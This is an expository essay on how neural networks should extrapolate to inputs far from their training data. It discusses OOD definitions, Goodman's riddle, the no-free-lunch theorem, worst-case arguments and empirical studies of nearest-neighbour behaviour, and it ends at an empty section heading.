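# How neural networks should extrapolate to inputs far from their training data

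## What it means for an input to be far from the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list. Training requires a set of examples, each pairing an input with its desired output, and a loss, which is a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. An algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then changes the parameters in small steps to lower the average loss on the examples. Training does not limit which inputs the network accepts afterwards. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will also return an output for a picture of an aeroplane, an X-ray or random static, and it is not obvious what the right output would be.

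Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of its inputs, so the network's function is made of linear pieces. A network that classifies inputs usually ends in a softmax, a formula that turns the raw class scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The layer just before that last step turns each input into a new list of numbers, and the space of those lists is the network's feature space. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, to make the network get it wrong.

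A toy problem with one number in and one number out shows the difficulty. The training pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), and the query is x = 100.5. The closest training input is 4, so copying its label gives 8. Averaging the four outputs gives 5. Continuing the straight line through the points gives 201. A fourth option is to abstain, by returning no number or passing the query to someone better placed to answer. The first three options each give a default prediction, which is an output for an input about which the training data provide little information. Picking 201, as most people would at sight, requires an assumption beyond the training data, because infinitely many other functions pass through the same four points.

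### Four meanings of "far"

The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs that the process behind the training data can produce. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines extrapolation as starting where test inputs range beyond this support. If the training data is normally distributed, this definition excludes no real number, because a normal distribution gives every real number some density. A more useful definition of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce.

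A finite sample does not reveal where the support of the training distribution ends. *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (2020) gives a proof for data on the number line, where some regions of the distribution are rarely sampled. A learner cannot distinguish a rare region from one outside the distribution until it has seen examples from the rare region, which takes on the order of 1/ε samples, where ε measures the region's rarity.

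Much of the field uses a looser definition, under which data are OOD whenever the test distribution differs from the training distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) writes this as $P_{tr}(X,Y) \neq P_{te}(X,Y)$. This definition applies to a whole test set. If every test input in the toy problem were 4, the two distributions would differ even though no input would be new. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the definition because people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general.

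The looseness shows up in benchmarks. *Positional Attention* (2024), a study of networks that carry out algorithms on lists of numbers, calculates an upper bound on how often a test list drawn from a widened range still falls in the training domain. The bound is about 44% for lists of two numbers and a scale factor of 2, and 0.34% for lists of eight numbers and a factor of 10. *TabularMath* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to predict the results of small computations, builds its OOD split by sorting examples by output. In its families of problems taken from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, 96.2% of the OOD queries had an answer larger than any in training, but on average 82.3% of the queries had every main input inside the training range. Whether those queries count as far depends on whether one looks at the inputs or the outputs.

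A purely geometric test is whether the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In the toy problem, it is the interval from 1 to 4. Under a common definition, prediction inside the hull is interpolation and prediction outside it is extrapolation. Many people believe that networks work well because they interpolate.

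Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue against that belief in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball lands in the convex hull of the old ones goes to 1 if N is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if N is below it. The theorem only describes the limit, so it gives no exact figure for any particular d. Still, the threshold at d = 100 is about 11 trillion points, and a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. So many points are needed because volume in high dimensions is concentrated near the boundary of a shape, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains, so each new point tends to lie beyond the others in some direction.

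The chance that a new point lands in the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest *flat* subspace that contains the data. This is true even if the data lie on a thin curved surface with far fewer degrees of freedom, as real images may in pixel space. Balestriero and colleagues tested a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the chance of landing in the hull still collapsed. A circle illustrates this without computation. If the training points are drawn from its rim, any further point on the rim will almost surely fall outside their hull, although it comes from the same process. The centre of the circle, which that process can never produce, will be inside the hull once the points surround it.

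Another objection is that the test should be done in feature space, where a trained network has arranged its inputs more tidily. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, already trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and kept only a few randomly chosen dimensions. With 10 dimensions, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the training hull. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Similarly, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had found that in pixel space every test image of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) fell outside the hull of its training set. The CIFAR-10 test images also all fell outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer near the end of a trained network.

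Networks classify these same test images well, so lying outside the hull cannot be what makes an input OOD. It also predicts error poorly in high dimensions, and Balestriero and colleagues call for geometrical definitions that track performance better. Their result is weaker evidence of good extrapolation than it is sometimes taken to be, because the hull test puts an ordinary new photograph and a screen of random static in the same category, and success on the photograph is no evidence about the static.

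An input's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside. For CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh found that the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. The hull's diameter was 13,621, and two training images were on average 4,838 apart. Randomly shuffling the pixels increased the distances to the hull by orders of magnitude. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope. Moderate extrapolation need not be negligible. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) points out that a test image must change considerably to reach the hull, and that the changes affect the object in the picture.

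Calling an input far from the training data assumes a metric, a rule for measuring how far apart two inputs are, and the choice of metric matters a good deal. In the toy problem, the query lies 96.5 units from its nearest training input, about 32 times the width of the training range. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is only a little over twice the width. The problem is worse for images. Yousefzadeh notes that moving a cat within the frame or changing the background can cover a large distance in pixel space, though the picture still shows a cat. Conversely, an adversarial example is a tiny pixel distance from the original image but produces a different output.

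Distance in feature space discards some of this irrelevant variation, but it may discard too much. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far its features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the spread of the training features. The score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dog image gets a larger distance than a randomly chosen image from the familiar classes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The dogs landed among the cats because nothing in the training task rewarded features that tell the two apart. The network's features therefore placed the dogs close to the training data, even though they are far from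 it by the support definition.

The remaining notion doesn't require choosing a metric by hand. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a test that labels the training inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, shuffles them together, trains a second classifier on part of the mixture, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near one half; accuracy clearly above that is evidence of a difference. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, use a closely related test to compute their OOD score, which is 0.5 for indistinguishable sets and 1 for perfectly separable ones.

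However, two datasets can be easy to separate without being far apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes networks trained to identify which of several large image collections a picture came from. Accuracy passed 80% in 16 of 20 combinations of collections, and reached 69.2% with six collections at once, where guessing would give about 17%. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports 82.0% accuracy for three of them, YFCC, CC12M and DataComp, which are all broad collections of everyday pictures. Networks can distinguish datasets by features that are irrelevant to the task. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes a medical imaging case in which harmonising the data across sites reduced separability while preserving the biological variation.

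The test also needs a batch of new inputs and cannot determine whether a single input is out of distribution. *Failing Loudly* (2018) used such a classifier to detect shifts between datasets. It could rank the inputs that looked least like the training data, but it did not label any single input as in or out of distribution.

The query 100.5 is far from the training data in all four senses, which makes the toy problem easier than most real ones. If the training process produces only whole numbers, the query x = 2.5 is outside the support but inside the convex hull. It is half a unit from its nearest neighbours, and a flexible enough classifier, given a batch of such inputs, could learn to distinguish them from the whole numbers.

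### Whether there is a right answer to find

None of these measures determines what the output should be. That requires knowing what the numbers represent, because the same four pairs can come from very different sources.

Suppose x is a weight in kilograms and y is the same weight in half-kilograms. The rule that produced the training pairs also applies to the query, so the answer is 201, however far 100.5 is from 4. Now suppose x is a weight in kilograms hung on a spring and y is how many centimetres the spring stretches. Something definite will happen at 100.5 kilograms, but the spring may stretch, deform or snap, and we can't tell which from four light weights. Finally, suppose y is the number on the door of the x-th house along the even side of a street. There is no 100.5th house, so every number is wrong, and the only right answer ("no such house") is outside the permitted set.

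Image classification has the same three cases. The correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat", even if the classifier was trained on photographs, because the label's ordinary meaning covers cartoons. A blurred animal has a breed, but it may be impossible to determine from the picture and the training set. If a cat-or-dog classifier is given a picture of an aeroplane, neither label is correct. Li and colleagues use the standard terms for these shifts. A covariate shift changes the inputs and preserves the labels, whereas a semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the network's training data, so the network "has no hope of reaching a correct label".

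These two names do not cover every case. Kang and colleagues formally define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The unit conversion and the spring both satisfy that definition. It guarantees that the question has an answer, or at least a definite spread of answers, but not that anyone could work it out from the examples. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most work on OOD detection concerns unseen classes. The survey also defines OOD inputs by purpose, as those to which a model cannot generalise or is not meant to. A definition does seem to need some reference to purpose. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues complain that the usual test sets differ from the training data in arbitrary ways and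 that nobody has clearly defined a good one.

An input's distance from the training data is largely independent of whether it has a correct output. The dogs that landed among the cats in feature space had no correct label, even though they were close to the training data. The unit conversion had a correct answer at any distance.

### What networks do and what they should do

We can find out whether a network returns 201, 5 or something else for x = 100.5 by training it on the four pairs and testing it, or by proving a theorem about networks of that type. Experiments can also support or refute Kang and colleagues' claim that predictions on strange inputs often drift towards a constant, but they can't show that the constant is the *right* output. The right output depends on the spring or the street, and on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

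The inference also fails in the other direction, since a cat-or-dog classifier may not abstain on aeroplanes even when there is a good argument that it should. Its softmax must spread a total probability of 1 over cat and dog, and Li and colleagues warn that it may confidently pick one of them if the aeroplane happens to share the features that distinguish the two animals. A network can also give the right answer on an input far from its training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that a perfect OOD detector, as the field defines it, flags every input from outside the training distribution, whatever the network does with it. In the unit-conversion version of the toy problem, such a detector would flag x = 100.5 even if the network correctly answered 201.

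## Why the training data alone do not settle the answer

The four training pairs of the toy problem, (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), fit the rule y = 2x. They also fit y = 2x + A sin(πx) for any number A, because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so all of these rules have zero training loss. At the query x = 100.5, the sine equals 1 and the rule returns 201 + A. The answer is 201 if A = 0, 8 (the label of the nearest training example) if A = −193, and 5 (the average of the training labels) if A = −196. Other values of A can give any other number.

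This is underdetermination, meaning that many functions fit the same data but disagree elsewhere. More data of the same kind would not remove it. Adding (5, 10), (6, 12) and so on up to (1000, 2000) would put training points on both sides of the query, but A could still take any value. A measurement between the whole numbers would determine A, but it would not rule out other families of rules. For example, finding 5 at x = 2.5 would force A to be 0, but 2x + B(x − 2.5) sin(πx) fits all five points for every B and gives 201 + 98B at the query. Real training sets can have the same ambiguity, for instance when an object's colour and its shape both predict the label.

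Which rule looks simpler depends on how we write the problem down, so a preference for simplicity does not by itself favor the straight line. Define a new quantity w = y − 9 sin(πx). On the training data w and y are equal, so their tables of values are identical. A learner that continues the straight line will return 201 from either table, but w = 201 means y = 210. The rule that is straight in w is wavy in y, and vice versa. A preference for straight lines therefore gives an answer only once someone has chosen which quantity should be straight, and the four training pairs give no basis for that choice.

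### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about ordinary reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), in an argument he called the new riddle of induction.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined before some time t is green. Each of these observations supports the hypothesis that all emeralds are green.
2. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
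3. Every emerald examined before t is then grue as well as green. For each report that an emerald was green, there is a parallel report that it was grue.
4. If a generalisation gains support from its instances whatever predicate it uses, the observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green".
5. The two hypotheses disagree about any emerald first examined after t. One predicts green and the other predicts blue.

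The argument does not require any emerald to change colour, since the definition only sorts emeralds by when someone examines them. Nor can "grue" be dismissed as artificial because its definition contains a date, since whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the speaker starts with. "Bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker the definition of "green" contains the date. The quantities y and w are related in the same way.

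People knew long before Goodman that past observations do not guarantee future ones. He added an argument against purely formal rules of induction. A rule that depends only on the form of the evidence ("all observed A's are B, so all A's are B") supports both predictions, and they contradict each other. Goodman therefore gave up the fourth step and kept the others. Only some predicates are fit for projecting from observed cases to new ones, and he held that they are the ones with a record of such use, which he called entrenched. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the formal relations among its sentences, and that wrong categories invalidate it "no matter how true the conclusion".

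Entrenchment describes which predicates people project. It less clearly gives a reason to expect the next emerald to be green, since speakers of the other language could cite their own record of past projections. Entrenchment is also of little direct use for a network, which starts from whatever list of numbers its designers chose as input.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goodman's argument compares two hypotheses, while the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all hypotheses. The computer scientist Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994, and David Wolpert gave the standard treatment in 1996 in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. The theorem concerns off-training-set error, the probability of a mistake on an input that is not in the training set.

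Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a precise statement for problems with two labels, 0 and 1. Take a finite or countable set of possible inputs. A learning situation assigns each input x a probability p(x) that its label is 1. Let U be the distribution over situations that makes each p(x) uniform between 0 and 1. Then, for every learning algorithm A, every distribution of inputs and every number of training examples n smaller than the number of possible inputs,

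$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim U}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[L_{\text{off}}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where S is a training set of n examples drawn from the situation and $L_{\text{off}}$ is the off-training-set error of the classifier that A produces from S. On average, every learner does exactly as well as a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N) from three yes-or-no features (hot, bright and smelly), which give eight possible bowls. Suppose the label depends only on these features and the training data cover six of the bowls, all labelled N. The other two bowls can be labelled in four ways, all consistent with the training data. Here is the error of three learners on those two bowls under each labelling.

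| Guesses for the two unseen bowls | Truth is N, N | Truth is N, T | Truth is T, N | Truth is T, T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, N (continue the pattern) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| T, T (reverse the pattern) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The six training labels have 64 possible combinations, and each leaves the same four possibilities for the other two bowls, so the average over all 256 labellings is still 1/2.

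The general proof for fixed labels takes any unseen input and pairs each labelling with the one that differs from it only at that input. Both labellings produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same guess under both, and the guess is wrong under exactly one. This holds however far the input is from the training data, so an unseen bowl that differs from a training bowl in one feature is as unpredictable, averaged over all labellings, as one that differs in all three.

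Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning algorithms, trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the *most* errors. Wolpert concluded that on average neither procedure beats the other, because the No Free Lunch theorem applies to any rule that turns a training set into predictions. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) grants that it is hard to produce actual cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, and that no scientist would choose it, but he claims that this preference rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has written down. His earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, made the same claim about any method that is fitted to a training set and expected to do well elsewhere,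 including neural networks trained by back-propagation (the usual way of calculating gradients).

### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on the uniform average. In the oatmeal case, this average makes "all eight bowls are N" as likely as any particular mixed sequence of labels, so six N's in a row carry no information about the seventh. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that this average describes a universe "in which learning is impossible". All learners are equal in such a universe, but this is not very troubling.

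Wolpert had anticipated the complaint, arguing that one can also average over the possible *non-uniform* distributions, and that as many of them favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Anyone who prefers an algorithm must then show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the unsupported assumption up a level, because the new average treats all distributions alike. They also question whether it means anything to say that the universe draws learning problems from a distribution. Their answer seems right as a reply to the claim that all algorithms are equally justified, but it has less force against Wolpert's later position, in which the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool and not a belief about the world. He still insists that merely calling the real distribution non-uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use.

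The theorem also holds only for some loss functions. It holds for zero-one loss, which counts every mistake equally, but the answer to the toy problem is a number, and people often score numbers by squared error. Wolpert (1995) found that under squared error some algorithms are better than others without any assumption about the target. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10. Guessing 5 gives an average squared error of about 17, while guessing 0 gives about 42. Guesses in the middle have an advantage, but it comes from the scoring rather than the training pairs. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, a reply to Wolpert, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that the strong form of the theorem requires a condition on the loss that is arguably too strict.

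So the theorem does not show that all learners perform equally well on real problems, or that 8 is as good an answer as 201 when the task is converting kilograms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse a weaker statement that does not need the uniform average. For any rule that takes only data as input, there is some learning situation in which it does badly and another such rule does well. No such rule is universal, and each has an inductive bias, meaning it prefers some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

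### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the usual reading of the theorem misdescribes how people use learning algorithms. The theorem treats an algorithm as a function of the data alone, but many standard methods take both the data and a model, which is the set of candidate rules the user is willing to consider and the source of the bias. We can then determine mathematically whether the method makes good use of the data given that model.

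Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If the model contains a finite number |F| of rules and the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |F|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 examples, that is about 1.9 percentage points, whatever the distribution. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the *most* training mistakes, comes equally close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an aberration to say that the two methods are equally justified.

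This bound is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, though the two seem to conflict. Under the theorem's uniform average, the best and worst rules in any fixed model both have an error close to 1/2 once the bound is tight, so picking the best one gains little. The theorem's focus on unseen inputs does not explain the apparent conflict. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million training examples, the expected error on unseen inputs differs from that on all inputs by less than about one in a million.

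The reply works well for ordinary test inputs but much less well for OOD inputs, because the bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this assumption can be relaxed a little "but not much beyond". The bound also covers only average error, so if the process behind the data almost never produces x = 100.5, a rule can be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its average. In the toy problem, the answer also depends on the choice of model. If the model is the set of straight lines, only y = 2x fits the four pairs, and the method returns 201. If the model is the set of rules 2x + A sin(πx), every rule fits the pairs perfectly, and the answer depends on how the method breaks ties.

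Neural networks are hard to describe as a method plus a model. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, and that set is too broad to express a useful assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald attribute the effective bias partly to the training algorithm, which reaches some perfect fits much more readily than others, apparently those that are simple in some sense. They conclude that method and bias are not clearly separate in deep learning. They are also unsure whether nearest-neighbour classification, the basis of one of the candidate defaults, can be recast as a method plus a model.

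The choice of model still needs justification. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) restates the position that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

### Facts about the domain

The philosopher John Norton gives a different answer, which he calls the material theory of induction. He holds that facts about the subject matter license each inference, and that there are no universal rules of induction to justify. One of his examples compares two inferences of the same form, one about the melting point of bismuth and the other about the melting point of wax. A few samples of bismuth are enough to establish the melting point of all bismuth, because samples of a chemical element generally agree in such properties. A few samples of wax establish much less, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

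For the emeralds, this approach would appeal to the cause of their green color, which is traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal. When someone examines a stone does not affect its chemistry, so the evidence supports "green" and not "grue". In the toy problem, the definition of a kilogram justifies the answer 201 for the unit conversion and rules out any wave between the whole numbers. For the spring, known physics supports a straight line only up to the point where the metal begins to deform.

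I think it is a mistake to resist the material theory of induction, because it can cover inputs far from the training data and the bound for empirical risk minimisation cannot.

People can determine how a network should extrapolate to inputs far from its training data only if they know a fact that holds for those inputs. A designer who trains a classifier on photographs can rarely name a fact that relates pixel values to labels in every picture the classifier might be given.

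The main objection is a regress. We know that samples of an element share a melting point because of earlier inductions, which needed their own facts to license them, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton escapes this regress, and they accept that their own account faces it too, because any reason for choosing a model rests on earlier inferences. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less worrying than the problem it replaces. On the older picture, which goes back to David Hume, all induction rests on the assumption that nature is uniform. On the local picture, each inference needs some assumption, but they don't all need the same one, and people can examine each assumption separately, as they usually do in disputes about evidence. Another philosopher, Marc Lange, objects that scientists have sometimes made good inductions in fields where they had almost no background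 theory.

Norton rejects every general scheme of induction, including Bayesian updating, which revises a starting set of probabilities as evidence arrives. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep general formal methods but ask the user to supply the local assumptions. On both accounts, the training pairs alone do not make 201 a better answer than 210.

### Three standards for a default

If a default prediction needs support from outside the data, there are at least three standards for what counts as support. People who argue about extrapolation do not always say which one they are using.

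**Correctness under a stated assumption.** A default meets this standard if it follows from an explicitly stated assumption. Bayesian learning is a clear example. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that if the starting probabilities express what a person believes, the Bayesian prediction is optimal according to those beliefs. The standard is easy to meet, since 8 is correct under the assumption that A = −193, so meeting it supports a default only if there is an independent reason to believe the assumption.

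**Smallest worst-case loss.** One lists the possible truths, finds the largest loss each output could incur, and picks the output whose largest loss is smallest. This requires a list of possibilities, but not knowledge of which are likely. If A can be any number, every numerical answer to the toy problem has an unlimited worst case, so this standard cannot choose between them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe Bayesian methods that minimise the worst case over the distributions in a chosen model, so the choice of model matters here too.

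Training examples usually capture only part of what the person who set the task wants. Knowing that person's purpose may settle cases that the examples leave open, and they may prefer no answer to a doubtful one. But they may never have considered inputs far from the training data, or may not be available to ask.

The spring shows how these can differ. If it keeps stretching by 2 cm per kilogram, the correct output for the 100.5 kg load is 201 cm. Suppose instead we know only that the load will drop between 0 and 300 cm, because the floor is 300 cm below, and that the loss is the absolute error in centimetres. The output with the smallest worst-case loss is then 150 cm, which can be wrong by at most 150 cm, whereas 201 cm can be wrong by 201 cm. If a mechanic asks because she wants to hang an engine from the spring, the right response is to abstain, since she would want to know that she cannot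 tell from tests with light weights whether it will hold.

Changing other details of the problem changes the recommendations, even though the training pairs stay the same. If abstaining is an option and is penalized as much as an error of 100 cm, it becomes the recommended choice under the worst-case standard too. If the question comes from a physics teacher who has told the class to treat the spring as ideal, the recommended answer under the third standard is 201.

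## Giving the label of the nearest training example

If the true rule can contain a wave of any height, no answer to the toy problem is better than another by the worst-case standard. Once we assume a limit on how fast the output changes, the best answer by that standard is 8, the label of the nearest training example.

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule stores every training example. For a new input, it returns the label of the stored example that is closest under a chosen metric. This divides the input space into Voronoi cells. Each training example's cell contains all the inputs closer to it than to any other example, and the rule gives the same answer throughout the cell. In the toy problem the cells meet at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the predictions form a staircase with steps at heights 2, 4, 6 and 8. The last step starts at 3.5 and never ends, so the rule returns 8 at x = 5, at x = 100.5 and at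 x = 1,000,000.

With more input dimensions and straight-line distance, the cells have flat walls halfway between neighbouring examples. A cell extends to infinity exactly when its example lies on the boundary of the convex hull of the training set. In high dimensions, a new point nearly always falls outside the hull of the others, so nearly every training image's cell probably extends to infinity. Very far out in any direction, the nearest example is the one that lies furthest in that direction. That example may well be unusual, and if its label is wrong, the rule gives that wrong label throughout an infinite region.

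### The worst-case argument

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the true rule f has this property and the training labels contain no errors. If the closest training example has label $y_i$ and lies at distance d from the query x, then

$$y_i - Ld \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; y_i + Ld,$$

so returning $y_i$ is wrong by at most Ld.

In the toy problem the labels rise by 2 for each unit of x, so L must be at least 2. With L = 2 and d = 96.5, the true value lies between 8 − 193 = −185 and 8 + 193 = 201. The other three examples do not narrow this range; (3, 6), for instance, gives −189 to 201. A rule that keeps rising at the same rate after x = 4 reaches 201, and one that falls at that rate after x = 4 reaches −185, so both ends are possible. The nearest example's label, 8, is the midpoint of this range, so it can be wrong by at most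 193. Averaging the labels gives 5, which could be wrong by as much as 196, and continuing the trend gives 201, which could be wrong by as much as 386.

The training examples and the Lipschitz limit alone cannot narrow the range any further. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a paper on the stability of classifiers, cites a 1934 result that any real-valued Lipschitz function defined on part of a space can be extended to the whole space with the same constant. So for every value in the range, some function fits the training examples, respects the limit, and takes that value at the query.

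The recommendation is also the same for any L. With L = 10, the range runs from −957 to 973, and 8 is still in the middle. Someone who believes only that some limit exists can therefore use the rule, but they can't say how wrong it might be.

Even under this assumption, the nearest label is not always the best worst-case answer. At x = 2.4 with L = 2, the examples at 2 and 3 together force the value to be 4.8, while the rule returns 4. Another answer can also be better when a query is about equally far from several examples. Suppose two examples 2 units apart have labels 0 and 2, L = 1, and a query is about 100 units from both but slightly closer to the first. The rule returns 0, which could be wrong by about 100, but an answer of 1 could be wrong by only about 99. The nearest label is never wrong by more than Ld, but another answer may have a slightly smaller error bound.

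The more serious problem is that the bound allows a range of values 386 wide in the toy problem, while the training labels span 6. A single weak fact can also change the recommended answer. If the numbers describe a spring, a hanging weight cannot push its end upwards, so the stretch at 100.5 kg lies between 0 and 201 cm. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is then 100.5 cm, more than twelve times the nearest label. The argument for 8 depends on counting a fall to −185 as much as a rise to 201, although the output rises from each training example to the next.

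### Separated classes

Labels such as "cat" and "dog" need a different argument, because a classifier jumps from one label to another and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes a gap between the classes. It calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart.

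Suppose a query is less than r from some cat picture. Every dog picture is at least 2r from that cat picture, so every dog picture is more than r from the query. The query is therefore closer to the cat picture than to any dog picture, and a classifier that picks the closest class labels it "cat". This label is right as long as changes smaller than r do not turn a cat into something else.

The classifier in the formal proof measures the distance to the whole class, including members missing from the training set. Yang and colleagues note that this classifier matches the 1-nearest-neighbour rule only with unlimited data, or when the full extent of each class is already known. With a finite training set, the argument covers queries within r of a training example.

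They also measured the gaps between classes in four image collections. They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and took the distance between two images to be the largest difference at any pixel. The closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10 and 0.737 apart in MNIST. The smallest distances between test images and training images of other classes were about the same. Two of the collections had a few duplicate or very noisy examples that didn't fit the pattern.

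For CIFAR-10, r is therefore about 0.106. The guarantee covers an image only if some training image differs from it by at most about a tenth of the full range at every pixel. A photograph of a new object is far outside this limit.

Separation between classes doesn't constrain the label of an input more than r from every training example, while the guarantee for numerical labels weakens with distance. Neither guarantee gives much reason to copy the nearest label far from the training data, so defending the rule there requires further facts about the task.

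### How closely trained networks follow the rule

Networks might give an input the label of its nearest training example whether or not they should. Yang, Rashtchian, Salakhutdinov and Chaudhuri tested this in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories* (revised 2023). They measured nearest category generalization (NCG) accuracy, the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for which a network predicts the label of the nearest training example. Despite its name, NCG accuracy does not measure whether the label is correct.

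In the first experiments, a network was trained on all but one class and then shown the missing class. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without aeroplanes has only nine labels it can give an aeroplane, so random guessing would match the label of the nearest training example about 11% of the time.

They compared ordinary training with adversarial training and TRADES, two methods that produce adversarially robust networks, which have learned to keep their predictions constant in a small ball around each training example. TRADES adds a penalty to the usual loss. An algorithm searches within distance r of each training image for the point where the network's output changes most, and the penalty grows with that change.

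On CIFAR-10, with straight-line distance between pixel values, ordinary networks had an average NCG accuracy of 24%, and robust networks averaged 34% to 37%, depending on the method and radius. On MNIST, ordinary networks averaged 49% and robust networks up to 60%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ordinary networks averaged 4% and robust networks up to 6%, compared with about 1% for guessing. All 80 networks in the comparison did better than chance.

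Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks gave about 63% of the unfamiliar images a different label from that of the nearest training example, so they resemble a nearest-neighbour classifier only by comparison with ordinary networks. Matching the nearest example's label more often than chance is also weak evidence that a network relies on pixel distance. Ordinary MNIST networks trained without 4s matched that label 76% of the time, compared with 27% for networks trained without 1s. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9, so a network that classified by shape would often agree with the nearest neighbour without using pixel distance. The increase in agreement from robust training is better evidence, because both kinds of network were given the same images.

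The simplest explanation for the gain, that the unfamiliar images lie inside the balls where training holds the prediction constant, is probably wrong. The researchers measured how far each unfamiliar image was from its nearest training image, then ran several attacks to find the closest adversarial example to that training image. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unfamiliar images were closer to the training image than the adversarial example was.

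A robust network can therefore keep the same prediction over a long distance towards a natural image, yet change it after a much smaller step in a worst-case direction. The paper attributes this to the inductive bias of robust networks, but that doesn't explain why the bias takes this form. For colour images in pixel space, predictions generally matched the label of the nearest training image less often when the images were further from the training set, while MNIST showed no clear trend.

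The choice of space affected NCG accuracy more than the training method did. When the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with feature vectors from a separately trained network, ordinary training gave an NCG accuracy of 82% and robust training at most 85%. They suggest that images of one class already vary little in that space, so robust training can improve accuracy less.

### Training a network to copy the nearest label

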